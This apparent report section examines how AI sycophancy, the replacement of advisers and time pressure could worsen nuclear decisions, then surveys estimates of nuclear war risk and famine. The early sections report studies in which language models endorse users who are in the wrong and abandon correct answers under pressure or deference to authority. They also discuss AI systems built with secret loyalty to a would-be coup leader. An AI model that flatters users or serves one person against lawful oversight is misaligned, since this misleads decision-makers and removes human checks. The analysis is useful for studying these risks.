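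AI could also make an unreliable leader more dangerous. It might give him the answers he wants, replace advisers who would have objected, reduce the number of people whose cooperation he needs, or speed up a crisis until he has to decide without sleep. Researchers have measured how readily language models agree with ordinary users. The case for the other effects rests mostly on argument, because nobody has observed them in a nuclear crisis.

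### How often models flatter their users

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, praise or reassure its users even when they are wrong. In November 2026, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reported tests of four models on stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal dispute. In 1,000 of the stories, the forum had found the writer at fault. For these, an automated judge checked whether the model endorsed the writer's view or conduct, softened its criticism, or accepted the writer's description of events. For another 1,000 disputes, the models read each side's version separately and said only whether the narrator was at fault. A model counted as sycophantic if it found neither narrator at fault.

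Klem and Peters tested each model on its public website and through the programming interface that developers use.

| Share of sycophantic results, all four measures combined | Public website | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

These totals include softened criticism, which may be ordinary tact. Clearing both sides of blame is harder to excuse, because the two judgements contradict each other. DeepSeek did this in 82 percent of disputes through the developer interface and in 43 percent on its website. If two rival governments consulted such a model about the same confrontation, each might hear that it was in the right.

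Neither column predicts how a government's own version of a model would respond to a president's staff. Klem and Peters also caution that results from personal disputes may not apply to other kinds of sycophancy.

### Giving way on facts

For a leader in a crisis, an AI system that agrees with a false claim is more dangerous than one that offers reassurance about a quarrel. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions about medicine, economics and business. After a model answered, a simulated user suggested a new, wrong answer. GPT-5.4 switched to it on 7 to 20 percent of questions, depending on the subject.

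The researchers had first asked GPT-5.4 each question 50 times to measure its consistency. It later switched on 6 to 17 percent of the questions it had answered the same way every time, and on 16 to 30 percent of those where its answers had varied. Models also switched more often when the user seemed to be an expert or the suggestion was plausible. A president who tells a model that an enemy is preparing to attack would often meet all of these conditions, since the evidence would be ambiguous, the suspicion plausible and the user the highest authority in the country. This is an inference, since the experiment did not involve officials or military questions.

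*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three small models on medical exam questions that included a wrong hint, attributed to people of different seniority. A hint attributed to a qualified physician cut accuracy from roughly 60 percent to between 15 and 34 percent, while the same hint attributed to a first-year student had almost no effect. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. In one example, a model worked out the correct medical facts and then chose the physician's answer, which contradicted them. An officer who skimmed such reasoning might find it convincing.

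The measured rates depend heavily on the test, so no single percentage describes how much a model flatters users. *Are You Sure You're Sure? (2026)* cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46 percent of answers, averaged over ten models. It also reports that phrasing a claim as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the result. Still, all of these tests found models that deferred to users when they should not have.

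### What flattery does to the user

Flattery from an AI system is dangerous only if it influences the leader. Cheng and colleagues tested its effect on ordinary people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who used a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. One of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that making the delivery more neutral without changing the content made no difference, so a neutral official tone would not necessarily protect a leader.

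A quarrel with a friend differs from a confrontation with a nuclear-armed state, in which a leader has advisers, intelligence reports and much more to lose. But participants preferred the model that misled them, and a leader who can choose his own tools may likewise keep a model that agrees with him and stop using one that does not, even if he is not trying to avoid criticism.

In *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik (2025) expects sycophantic software used in military planning to reinforce commanders' existing biases at first and, over time, to make whole organisations trust it too much. His argument is theoretical and includes no measurements from military units.

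### Replacing advisers who would have objected

Leaders had flatterers long before chatbots existed. A model could be an improvement on advisers who all fear the leader, because fear of dismissal would not affect its advice. The danger is greater where a leader still has independent advisers and starts to consult them less.

The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned in Washington in 2025 that AI models might "accidentally take over the world", without any malice, if people in authority, including a president, came to rely on them too much. No public evidence shows that a leader has replaced a nuclear adviser with a model.

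Some leaders are more likely than others to make such a change. In the Texas National Security Review discussion, McDermott notes that personalist and authoritarian leaders tend to value loyalty over competence. When a leader dismisses his experts, the people who remain normally cannot write a convincing technical case. A language model makes it easier for them to write one. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* warns that such models can state false information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. A poorly informed envoy could then bring the president a fluent brief with the same errors in it.

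Human advisers can also do things that a model normally cannot. A specialist may recognise a false claim from years of experience, insist on a meeting, resign in protest or testify to Congress afterwards. If a model's answer contradicts a leader, the leader can close the window without anyone else finding out.

Advisers can lose influence even if they keep their jobs. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes between a commander who sees several options but trusts the one the software recommends too much, and a commander who never sees the alternatives because the software has already removed them. Advisers who work from the same shortened list don't see those alternatives either. Shanahan wants American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Advisers would then at least know where to look for omissions.

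### Fewer people who can refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this limit on power. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse to help a leader seize power illegally, but the leader could replace them with AI systems built to be loyal to him. Developers or officials might also build secret loyalties into systems that others use, or a small group might keep the most powerful systems to itself.

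Their argument is about seizing power and looks ahead to systems far more capable than those that governments use now. A little arithmetic shows why it may also matter for nuclear orders. Suppose that an order needs the cooperation of *n* people, each with an independent chance *r* of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If each person's chance of refusing, *r*, is 10 percent, a group of 20 would all comply 12 percent of the time, and a group of five 59 percent of the time. Replacing 15 of the 20 people with obedient software therefore makes the order almost five times as likely to go through. Real refusals are not independent, since one officer's refusal can encourage others to refuse. A leader can also often replace a person who refuses.

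In the United States, this would change little in the final minutes before a launch, because the president already needs few people and the crews know almost nothing about the reasons for the order. AI could remove more human judgement earlier, for example if a president wanted a new first-strike option and software replaced the planners and lawyers who might have warned others. AI could also protect a leader whom others are trying to remove. If the Soviet plotters of August 1991 had commanded obedient armed machines instead of reluctant troops, the struggle over the nuclear briefcases might have lasted much longer.

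AI systems could in principle refuse unlawful orders too, and more consistently than frightened officers. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, so 20 copies do not provide 20 independent chances of refusal. If the model had a 10 percent chance of refusing an order and all 20 copies acted alike, the order would go through 90 percent of the time. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. But nuclear commanders might resist software that can refuse orders, because it could also block a legitimate order to retaliate.

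### One tired person

AI can speed up the work of a president's staff but not the president's own thinking. A report normally passes through several offices, where people can question it, before it reaches the president. If software produces a new assessment every few minutes, fewer people may check each one, and the president may face many more decisions in a night.

Tiredness measurably impairs performance. In 1997 Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid kept 40 volunteers awake and repeatedly tested their hand-eye coordination. After 17 hours, the volunteers did about as badly as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, the legal limit for driving in many countries. A leader who gets up at six in the morning has been awake that long by eleven at night. However, the test did not measure political judgement, and no comparable experiment covers leaders in a crisis.

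Haste also makes the other problems harder to detect. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation. A rested leader with a day to decide could have a second team check a model's output, but a tired leader with ten minutes has to either trust it or ignore it.

### How AI could correct a leader

The same tools could protect against an unreliable leader or adviser. Steve Witkoff implied that the fuel at Tehran's research reactor was enough for a bomb, when it was too little. A model with access to the international inspectors' reports could have been used to catch this error, simply by comparing his claim with a public document. But people might not have asked for the check or listened to the result.

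*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that when a user and an outside source proposed different wrong answers, models followed the source more often, in many cases by a large margin. Adding good documents may therefore counteract the influence of a leader's opinion on a model. But models also moved further towards a claim when its source was described as more accurate, so a forged report labelled as reliable could mislead them. Software can expose a false report only if it has independent evidence to check the report against.

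AI could also add restrained options to the list a leader sees. A leader who is shown only strikes may never consider a pause, a message through a third country or a delayed response, and software can draft these options as quickly as it drafts attack plans. Elbaum and Panter's experiment showed that a short instruction can make a small model less aggressive. Somebody on the president's staff would have to write such an instruction and keep it in place when the president was angry.

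A model might also warn of an adviser's bias, for instance by listing the adviser's past wrong forecasts or arguing the opposite case. This would help against overconfidence, which people see more easily in others than in themselves. However, McDermott points out that models learn from human material and often magnify human biases, so the warning may itself be biased. A leader could also use the past errors to discredit an adviser who is right this time.

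Training can reduce the risk of flattery. Asser Institute's *[New publication] “Digital yes-men* describes two approaches from Kwik's work. Developers can penalise a model for agreeing with false statements, and officers can learn to avoid wording that invites agreement. For example, an analyst would ask "What are these launchers doing?" instead of "These launchers are preparing to fire, aren't they?" Staff can learn this in peacetime, but it is hard to make a president learn it.

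No published study has tested these benefits in a realistic nuclear crisis. They also all depend on somebody wanting to hear even an unwelcome answer, so AI is likely to improve a careful leader's decisions more than a reckless leader's.

### An illustrative event tree

An event tree breaks a disaster into steps and gives each step a probability. American nuclear safety regulators have used the method since a reactor study in 1975. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose using it for AI in nuclear command. In their example, software first reports a threat that does not exist. The later steps are whether another system corrects the error, whether an operator checks the original data, and whether the false threat leads to a strike recommendation.

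The tree below shows how a misleading assessment could reach an unreliable leader. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Each percentage applies only if the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Starting case | Last three steps twice as likely |
|---|---|---|
| A severe crisis occurs in a given year | 2% | 2% |
| A misleading assessment reaches the leader | 10% | 20% |
| The leader acts on it and orders nuclear use | 5% | 10% |
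| Nobody stops the order | 50% | 100% |
| **Nuclear use by this route, per year** | **0.005%** | **0.04%** |
| **Nuclear use by this route, over 50 years** | **about 0.25%** | **about 2%** |

Multiplying the steps in the starting case gives a yearly risk of 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000. Doubling three of the steps multiplies that risk by eight (2 × 2 × 2). Two of these changes look modest on their own, but doubling the last step means that nobody ever stops an order. The 50-year figures assume that the yearly risk stays constant. The tree leaves out every other route to nuclear war, including a deliberate attack by a well-informed leader.

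Suppose that AI halves the share of misleading assessments, from 10 to 5 percent. If nothing else changes, the risk also halves, to 0.0025 percent a year or about 0.12 percent over 50 years. But a leader may trust a system more because it is usually right. If he becomes twice as likely to act on a misleading assessment, the risk returns to 0.005 percent a year. If officials also trust the system so much that nobody stops the order, the risk rises to 0.01 percent a year, twice the starting value.

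This is another reason to test the software together with the people who use it. AI lowers the risk in this way only if better assessments outweigh any increase in the chance that people act on a wrong one.

Saltini and Pan suggest, as an example, that governments might aim to keep the risk of accidental launch below one in 10 million a year. The risk in the starting case is 500 times higher. To reach the target through better assessments alone, AI would have to cut the share that are misleading from 10 percent to 0.02 percent. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method is weak at measuring human and organisational failures, which the last two steps describe. Such failures are hard to measure because a president can't be tested thousands of times, as a sensor can.

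### When the dangers rise together

An event tree is correct if each probability describes the situation that the earlier steps have produced. But analysts are likely to use averages across governments, such as how often assessments are misleading or how often officials would let an order through. This underestimates the risk when the same governments are bad at all three steps.

A leader who values loyalty may make three failures more likely at once. He may dismiss the experts who catch false reports, prefer an AI model that agrees with him, and appoint officials who will not resist him.

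Suppose a country has careful governments half the time and careless ones the other half, and a crisis is equally likely under either.

| | Careful government | Careless government | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading assessment | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Leader acts on it | 2.5% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Nobody stops the order | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Nuclear use per year, with a 2% chance of crisis | 0.0006% | 0.017% | 0.00875% |

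The average risk is now 0.00875 percent a year, 75 percent higher than in the starting case, even though the average for each of the three steps is unchanged. Multiplying those averages would still give 0.005 percent. If careless governments also have more crises, say a 3 percent chance a year compared with 1 percent under careful ones, the average risk rises to about 0.013 percent.

The dangers do not always increase together. In 1974 James Schlesinger tried to add a check because he distrusted Richard Nixon. Other officials who doubt a leader may also examine his orders more closely. If that happened regularly, worse leaders would face stronger resistance, and multiplying the average chance of a dangerous order by the average chance that officials carry it out could overstate the risk. But this resistance depends on the leader not having replaced those officials yet.

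In the example with equal chances of a crisis, careless governments account for 96 percent of the risk. If AI halved misleading assessments under both kinds of government, the total risk would halve. But if it halved them only under careful governments, because only those governments check its answers and tolerate being contradicted, the total risk would fall by less than 2 percent.

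## How likely nuclear war is and how many it could kill

The percentages in the event tree only illustrated how risks combine. Researchers usually estimate the chance of nuclear war by counting past events, multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a scenario, or asking forecasters. Their estimates range from a few hundredths of a percent to more than 2 percent a year, partly because the researchers are estimating different things.

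### Counting past events

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of something that has rarely or never happened. If an event has occurred in *k* of the past *n* years, the chance that it occurs next year is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With no nuclear use in 81 years, Laplace's rule gives a yearly chance of 1.2 percent. The rule starts by assuming that every yearly rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. A common alternative, which starts by giving more weight to very low and very high rates, produces 0.6 percent. Counting 1945 as a year of nuclear use raises Laplace's figure to 2.4 percent, so estimates from the same history can differ by a factor of four.

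Estimating the risk from the number of years without nuclear war treats 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, like any other year. Researchers can get more data by including near misses, such as past false alarms. Seth Baum and colleagues listed 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war in *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018). But researchers then have to judge how close each incident came to war, and governments keep many of the records secret. The historical record is also biased, because researchers would not be here to study it if a nuclear war had killed nearly everyone.

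### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Martin Hellman, an engineer best known for his work on cryptography, estimated the annual risk of a full-scale nuclear war starting from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 percent a year. He assumed that one in three such events would start a crisis, that a crisis had a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to the use of nuclear weapons, and that their use had a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year.

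The top of that range is 25 times the bottom because Hellman's estimates for two steps each span a factor of five. The method shows which steps matter and what would reduce the risk, but there is almost no historical data on the last steps. Like the event tree, it leaves out other routes to war, which makes the total too low.

### Asking forecasters

Forecasters can take account of things that are hard to put into a formula, such as a leader's character or the state of an alliance. The largest survey of forecasts about nuclear war is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in October 2024. For this survey, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) questioned 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people who had outperformed experts and intelligence analysts in forecasting tournaments. The experts needed at least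 five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree, and most worked at universities or think tanks. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys between March and August 2024.

The researchers mainly asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. They call this a nuclear catastrophe. Their definition excludes a single strike on a battlefield, and probably most single strikes on cities, so the results are not estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons will be used at all.

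| Group | Median forecast | Range of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 110 experts | 5% | 1–18.5% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% |
| 401 members of the American public | 10% | 1–35% |

The experts who gave high forecasts pointed to tensions between nuclear-armed states, new military technologies and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave low forecasts argued that deterrence had worked since 1945 and that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at cities. The median expert thought that the risk would triple if fighting between Russia and the United States killed more than 500 people in a year, and would slightly more than double if China invaded Taiwan.

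Experts and superforecasters disagreed most sharply about the risk of a mistaken nuclear strike. The median expert gave a 1.3 percent chance that, before 2030, a state would wrongly conclude it was under attack and fire a nuclear weapon that exploded. The median superforecaster gave 0.1 percent. Both groups thought such an event would triple the risk of a catastrophe.

It is hard to say which group to believe. The superforecasters have a measured record, but most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions about the next one to six months. The experts know more about nuclear weapons, but people who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to become experts on it. Nobody can check the main forecast until 2045, and even then a single outcome could not show whether 5 percent or 1 percent was the better estimate. The sample included very few people from Russia, China or the Koreas, and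 the survey was only in English.

Earlier surveys covered different events. In 2005, 79 specialists in nonproliferation and national security gave a median 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2 percent a year. No attack occurred, which is consistent with a 20 percent forecast. In a 2022 tournament, experts put the yearly risk of a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity at about 0.1 percent, and superforecasters put it at about half that. These estimates are compatible because an attack with one bomb is much more likely than a war that kills 800 million people.

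Forecasts can also differ widely on the same question. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collected predictions from autumn 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. In early October, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of this happening within 12 months at 16 percent. Six weeks later, Good Judgment, a rival group, put it at 5 percent. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at 17 percent, while Samotsvety gave 1.6 percent for a nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine within a year.

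Harvard's Belfer Center, in its notice for the seminar *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, presents forecasting as a complement to formal models, scenarios, wargames and surveys, because each of those methods has limits. Even a rough number can prevent misunderstandings. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the odds of success at 30 percent but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as encouraging.

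During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, some of Kennedy's advisers favoured whichever plan was most likely to remove the Soviet missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, while others wanted to keep that risk as low as possible. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) uses their disagreement to show that forecasts influence policy whether or not officials call them forecasts. Such a choice depends heavily on whether a "small" risk means one in ten or one in 1,000.

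### What forecasters think would help

Williams and colleagues also asked participants how much each of six policies would change the risk of a catastrophe. They told participants to count only each policy's own effect and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between governments.

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts / superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts / superforecasters |
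|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network among all nuclear-armed states | 25% / 15% | 15% / 10% |
| Fail-safe reviews in all nuclear-armed states | 20% / 10% | 15% / 7% |
| Shared method for assessing AI in NC3, and a moratorium on high-risk AI there | 20% / 7% | 20% / 9% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the ban on nuclear tests | 10% / 5% | 6.5% / 5% |
| End of the American president's sole authority | 10% / 3% | 10% / 4% |
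| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% / 3% | 5% / 5% |

The median expert thought adopting all six policies would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought it would reduce the risk by 42 percent. If the policies' effects were independent, the experts' estimates for the individual policies would combine to a reduction of about 65 percent, so participants apparently expected the effects to overlap.

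Ending sole authority was the most divisive of the six. About one in ten participants thought it would increase the risk, by slowing the American response or making deterrence less credible. Most participants also thought an American no-first-use policy would make no difference. These answers are evidence against sole authority being the main cause of nuclear danger, but the question was about deaths above 10 million by any route and in any country. A reform could greatly reduce the risk of an impulsive American first strike and still make little difference to that overall risk.

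The forecasts for the AI policy are the survey's most direct evidence on AI. The median expert expected the policy to cut the risk by a fifth, which implies that AI in nuclear command adds noticeably to the danger. The superforecasters expected a much smaller reduction. Only five states would have adopted the policy (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), so the forecasts are not estimates of how much AI adds to the risk worldwide.

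AI could make missile submarines easier to detect. Participants also considered this possibility, and the median participant would not have changed their forecast, although some expected the risk to rise and others expected it to fall. This result weighs against the fear that easier detection would destabilise deterrence, but the question covered detection only up to 2030.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a separate project with the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which professional forecasters estimated how likely confidence-building measures on AI and nuclear weapons were to succeed. These forecasts can help diplomats choose which measures to propose, but they do not measure the danger that AI creates.

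The Williams forecasts all predate the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, the attacks on Iran and the end of New START. A later survey, the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025), found that 48 percent of 357 strategists expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who expected nuclear use, not the probability of it. If every respondent had put the chance at 40 percent, none would have expected nuclear use and the figure would have been zero.

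### From a forecast to a yearly rate

A forecast for 2045 is easier to compare with other risks as a yearly rate. The experts' 5 percent chance of a catastrophe over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045 is equivalent to about 0.24 percent a year (1 − 0.95^(1/21)). Small chances add up over the years, as they did over the moves in Payne's games. If the yearly rate stayed constant, the chance over 50 years would be about 11 percent.

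| Median forecast | By 2045 | Per year | Over 50 years, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 5% | 0.24% | 11% |
| Public | 10% | 0.5% | 22% |

The yearly risk of nuclear war is unlikely to stay constant. A new leader, a war or the end of a treaty can change it within days. Better sensors or the loss of experienced officials may change it more slowly. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent in each of 45 calm years and 2 percent in each of five dangerous ones. The chance of nuclear war over the 50 years is then about 14 percent, and the five dangerous years account for more than two-thirds of it. An analyst who saw only calm years and assumed they would continue would estimate about 5 percent.

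The 50-year figures in the table therefore show what the forecasts would imply if nothing changed. The participants made no predictions for the 2070s. Governments can also lower the rate, which is why the participants were asked about policies.

### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known measure of nuclear danger is the Doomsday Clock, which does not give a probability. On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that Manhattan Project scientists helped to found in 1945, moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Midnight stands for global catastrophe, and the Bulletin's experts move the hands based on whether they think governments have dealt with threats to civilisation (UChicago News, *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*, 2026).

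The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) explains that the Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the Doomsday Clock each year after consulting a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The board considers climate change, AI and disinformation as well as nuclear weapons, so a change in the time need not reflect a change in nuclear risk. The seconds also do not convert into percentages, so the move from 89 to 85 does not mean that catastrophe is 4 or 5 percent more likely.

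The Clock also misses short crises. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban Missile Crisis because the crisis began and ended between two settings. The Clock records an expert group's general judgement and draws attention to it, but officials cannot use it to decide whether one policy reduces the risk more than another.

### Deaths from blast, fire and fallout

The smallest nuclear catastrophe in the forecasting survey would kill 10 million people, and the largest could kill several billion, with famine accounting for most of the difference.

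A nuclear explosion kills at once through blast, heat and a burst of radiation. The death toll depends mainly on how many weapons explode over cities. Fallout is radioactive material that later falls to the ground. It is worst when a weapon explodes at or near the surface, because the fireball sucks up soil and debris. This might happen in an attack on missile silos. Much of the fallout lands within a day, and people downwind can reduce their exposure by staying indoors.

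Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied nuclear winter since the 1980s, roughly estimated how many people each effect of a nuclear war could kill for a lecture at Stanford in October 2026. Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Toon thinks the direct deaths are fairly easy to calculate but the environmental ones are difficult to predict.

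### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear winter would begin with fires. Heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more by damaging buildings. If there is enough to burn, the fires may merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air carries soot upwards.

The soot's effect depends on how high it rises. Rain and snow usually remove it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can remain for years in the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. Sunlight heats the dark particles and the air around them, which can lift them higher.

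Soot in the stratosphere absorbs sunlight that would otherwise reach the ground. The land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) projects disruption to the water cycle within two weeks. Smoke and nitrogen oxides would also damage the ozone layer, letting in more ultraviolet light. Crops would get less warmth, light and water, including in countries that took no part in the war.

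Lili Xia and colleagues, including Toon, modeled this chain in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022). They used a climate model to simulate the effects of different amounts of soot, calculated crop and fish production from the results, and estimated how many people the remaining food could support. The table gives four of their cases. The first three are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between Russia and the United States and its allies.

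| Weapons used | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

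In the smallest case, calories from the world's crops fell by about 7 percent on average over the first five years. In the largest, they fell by about 90 percent within three to four years.

The last column assumes that countries stop trading food and that each gives as many of its people as it can just enough to survive, while the rest starve. Continued trade, hardier crops or emergency foods such as seaweed could save many of them. Deaths could also be higher, because people might share food much less efficiently and the study leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser and crop damage from extra ultraviolet light.

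The largest case also uses more weapons than the roughly 4,000 warheads that all nuclear-armed states together have deployed. Governments could bring more out of storage, but a war would probably destroy many weapons before anyone fired them. Published estimates mostly put the yields of Indian and Pakistani weapons below 100 kilotons, so the figure of 2.1 billion deaths also comes from a severe version of a war between the two countries.

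### The dispute over soot

Xia's food calculations assume that soot reaches the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned that assumption in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018). They simulated the fires from 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each in a war between India and Pakistan. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, and the weather soon removed it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

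When Reisner's group simulated 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly in the upper atmosphere, their climate model gave results similar to those of earlier studies. The two sides therefore largely agree about what that much soot would do there, but disagree about how much would reach that height.

Alan Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that Reisner's group had modelled a suburban part of Atlanta with too little to burn, and had stopped the fire simulation after 40 minutes. A dense Indian or Pakistani city might burn longer and hotter. The Los Alamos group answered that even with much more fuel, little soot reached the stratosphere. But researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that smoke stayed low with little fuel and could rise much higher with dense fuel. It could then cool the planet for about four years, less time than in earlier studies.

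A short formula shows why estimates can differ so much. The mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere is roughly

*A* × *F* × *b* × *e* × *s*,

where *A* is the area that catches fire, *F* the fuel per unit of area, *b* the share of the fuel that burns, *e* the soot from each kilogram burned and *s* the share of soot that rises high enough. If each of the five values were half of what a researcher had assumed, the total would be one thirty-second as large. Five million tonnes would shrink to about 160,000.

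Neither side can test its model on a real case. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but the city was built largely of wood, and modern buildings contain more concrete and plastic. Critics can point to interests on both sides, since Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and Robock and Toon have campaigned against them, but those interests do not show which model is right.

### Official assessments

In a 2021 defense law, Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the question. Their report did not settle the dispute over soot. The committee ran no models of its own and excluded the effects of fallout. It concluded that the largest physical uncertainties are about the fires and their smoke, including what cities contain that could burn, how rubble burns and how much soot it gives off. How people and economies would respond is also very uncertain. Errors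 at each step carry over into the next, so estimates of famine are less certain than estimates of cooling.

The committee criticised some of the assumptions behind the most severe results. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than states now have, and some assumed that states would fire every weapon. The committee thought states were more likely to fire about half, and it proposed four scenarios for future research, with one, 150, 400 and 2,000 detonations. At the launch, it urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. It also wanted several research groups to run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do. In the notice for his October 2026 lecture, Toon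 said that no federal agency had developed a research programme.

Extreme cases still matter for policy, even if they are unlikely. Suppose a nuclear catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of killing 50 million people and a 10 percent chance of killing 3 billion. The average is 345 million deaths, and the less likely outcome accounts for 87 percent of it. Halving the chance of that outcome would save more lives on average than preventing every death in the more likely one. Williams and colleagues warn against using their survey to compare the value of policies because it treats all wars above 10 million deaths alike.

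A second review is under way at the United Nations, where the General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists in December 2024 to study the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming and economies, from the first days to decades later. Britain, France and Russia voted against it. *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, an article by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says such opposition proves that these governments want to keep the facts from the public. But a government could also oppose the panel because it expects campaigners to use its findings to argue against nuclear deterrence.

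That expectation has some basis. The panel's co-deputy chair, Masao Tomonaga, is a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bombing. At its first meeting in September 2025, he said he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). Existing studies do not establish this, and even in Xia's largest case more than a billion people are still alive after two years. The panel's credibility will depend partly on how it treats research such as Reisner's.

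The panel consulted governments and outside groups in New York in April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's work as continuing in November. The panel's report is due to go to the General Assembly in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.
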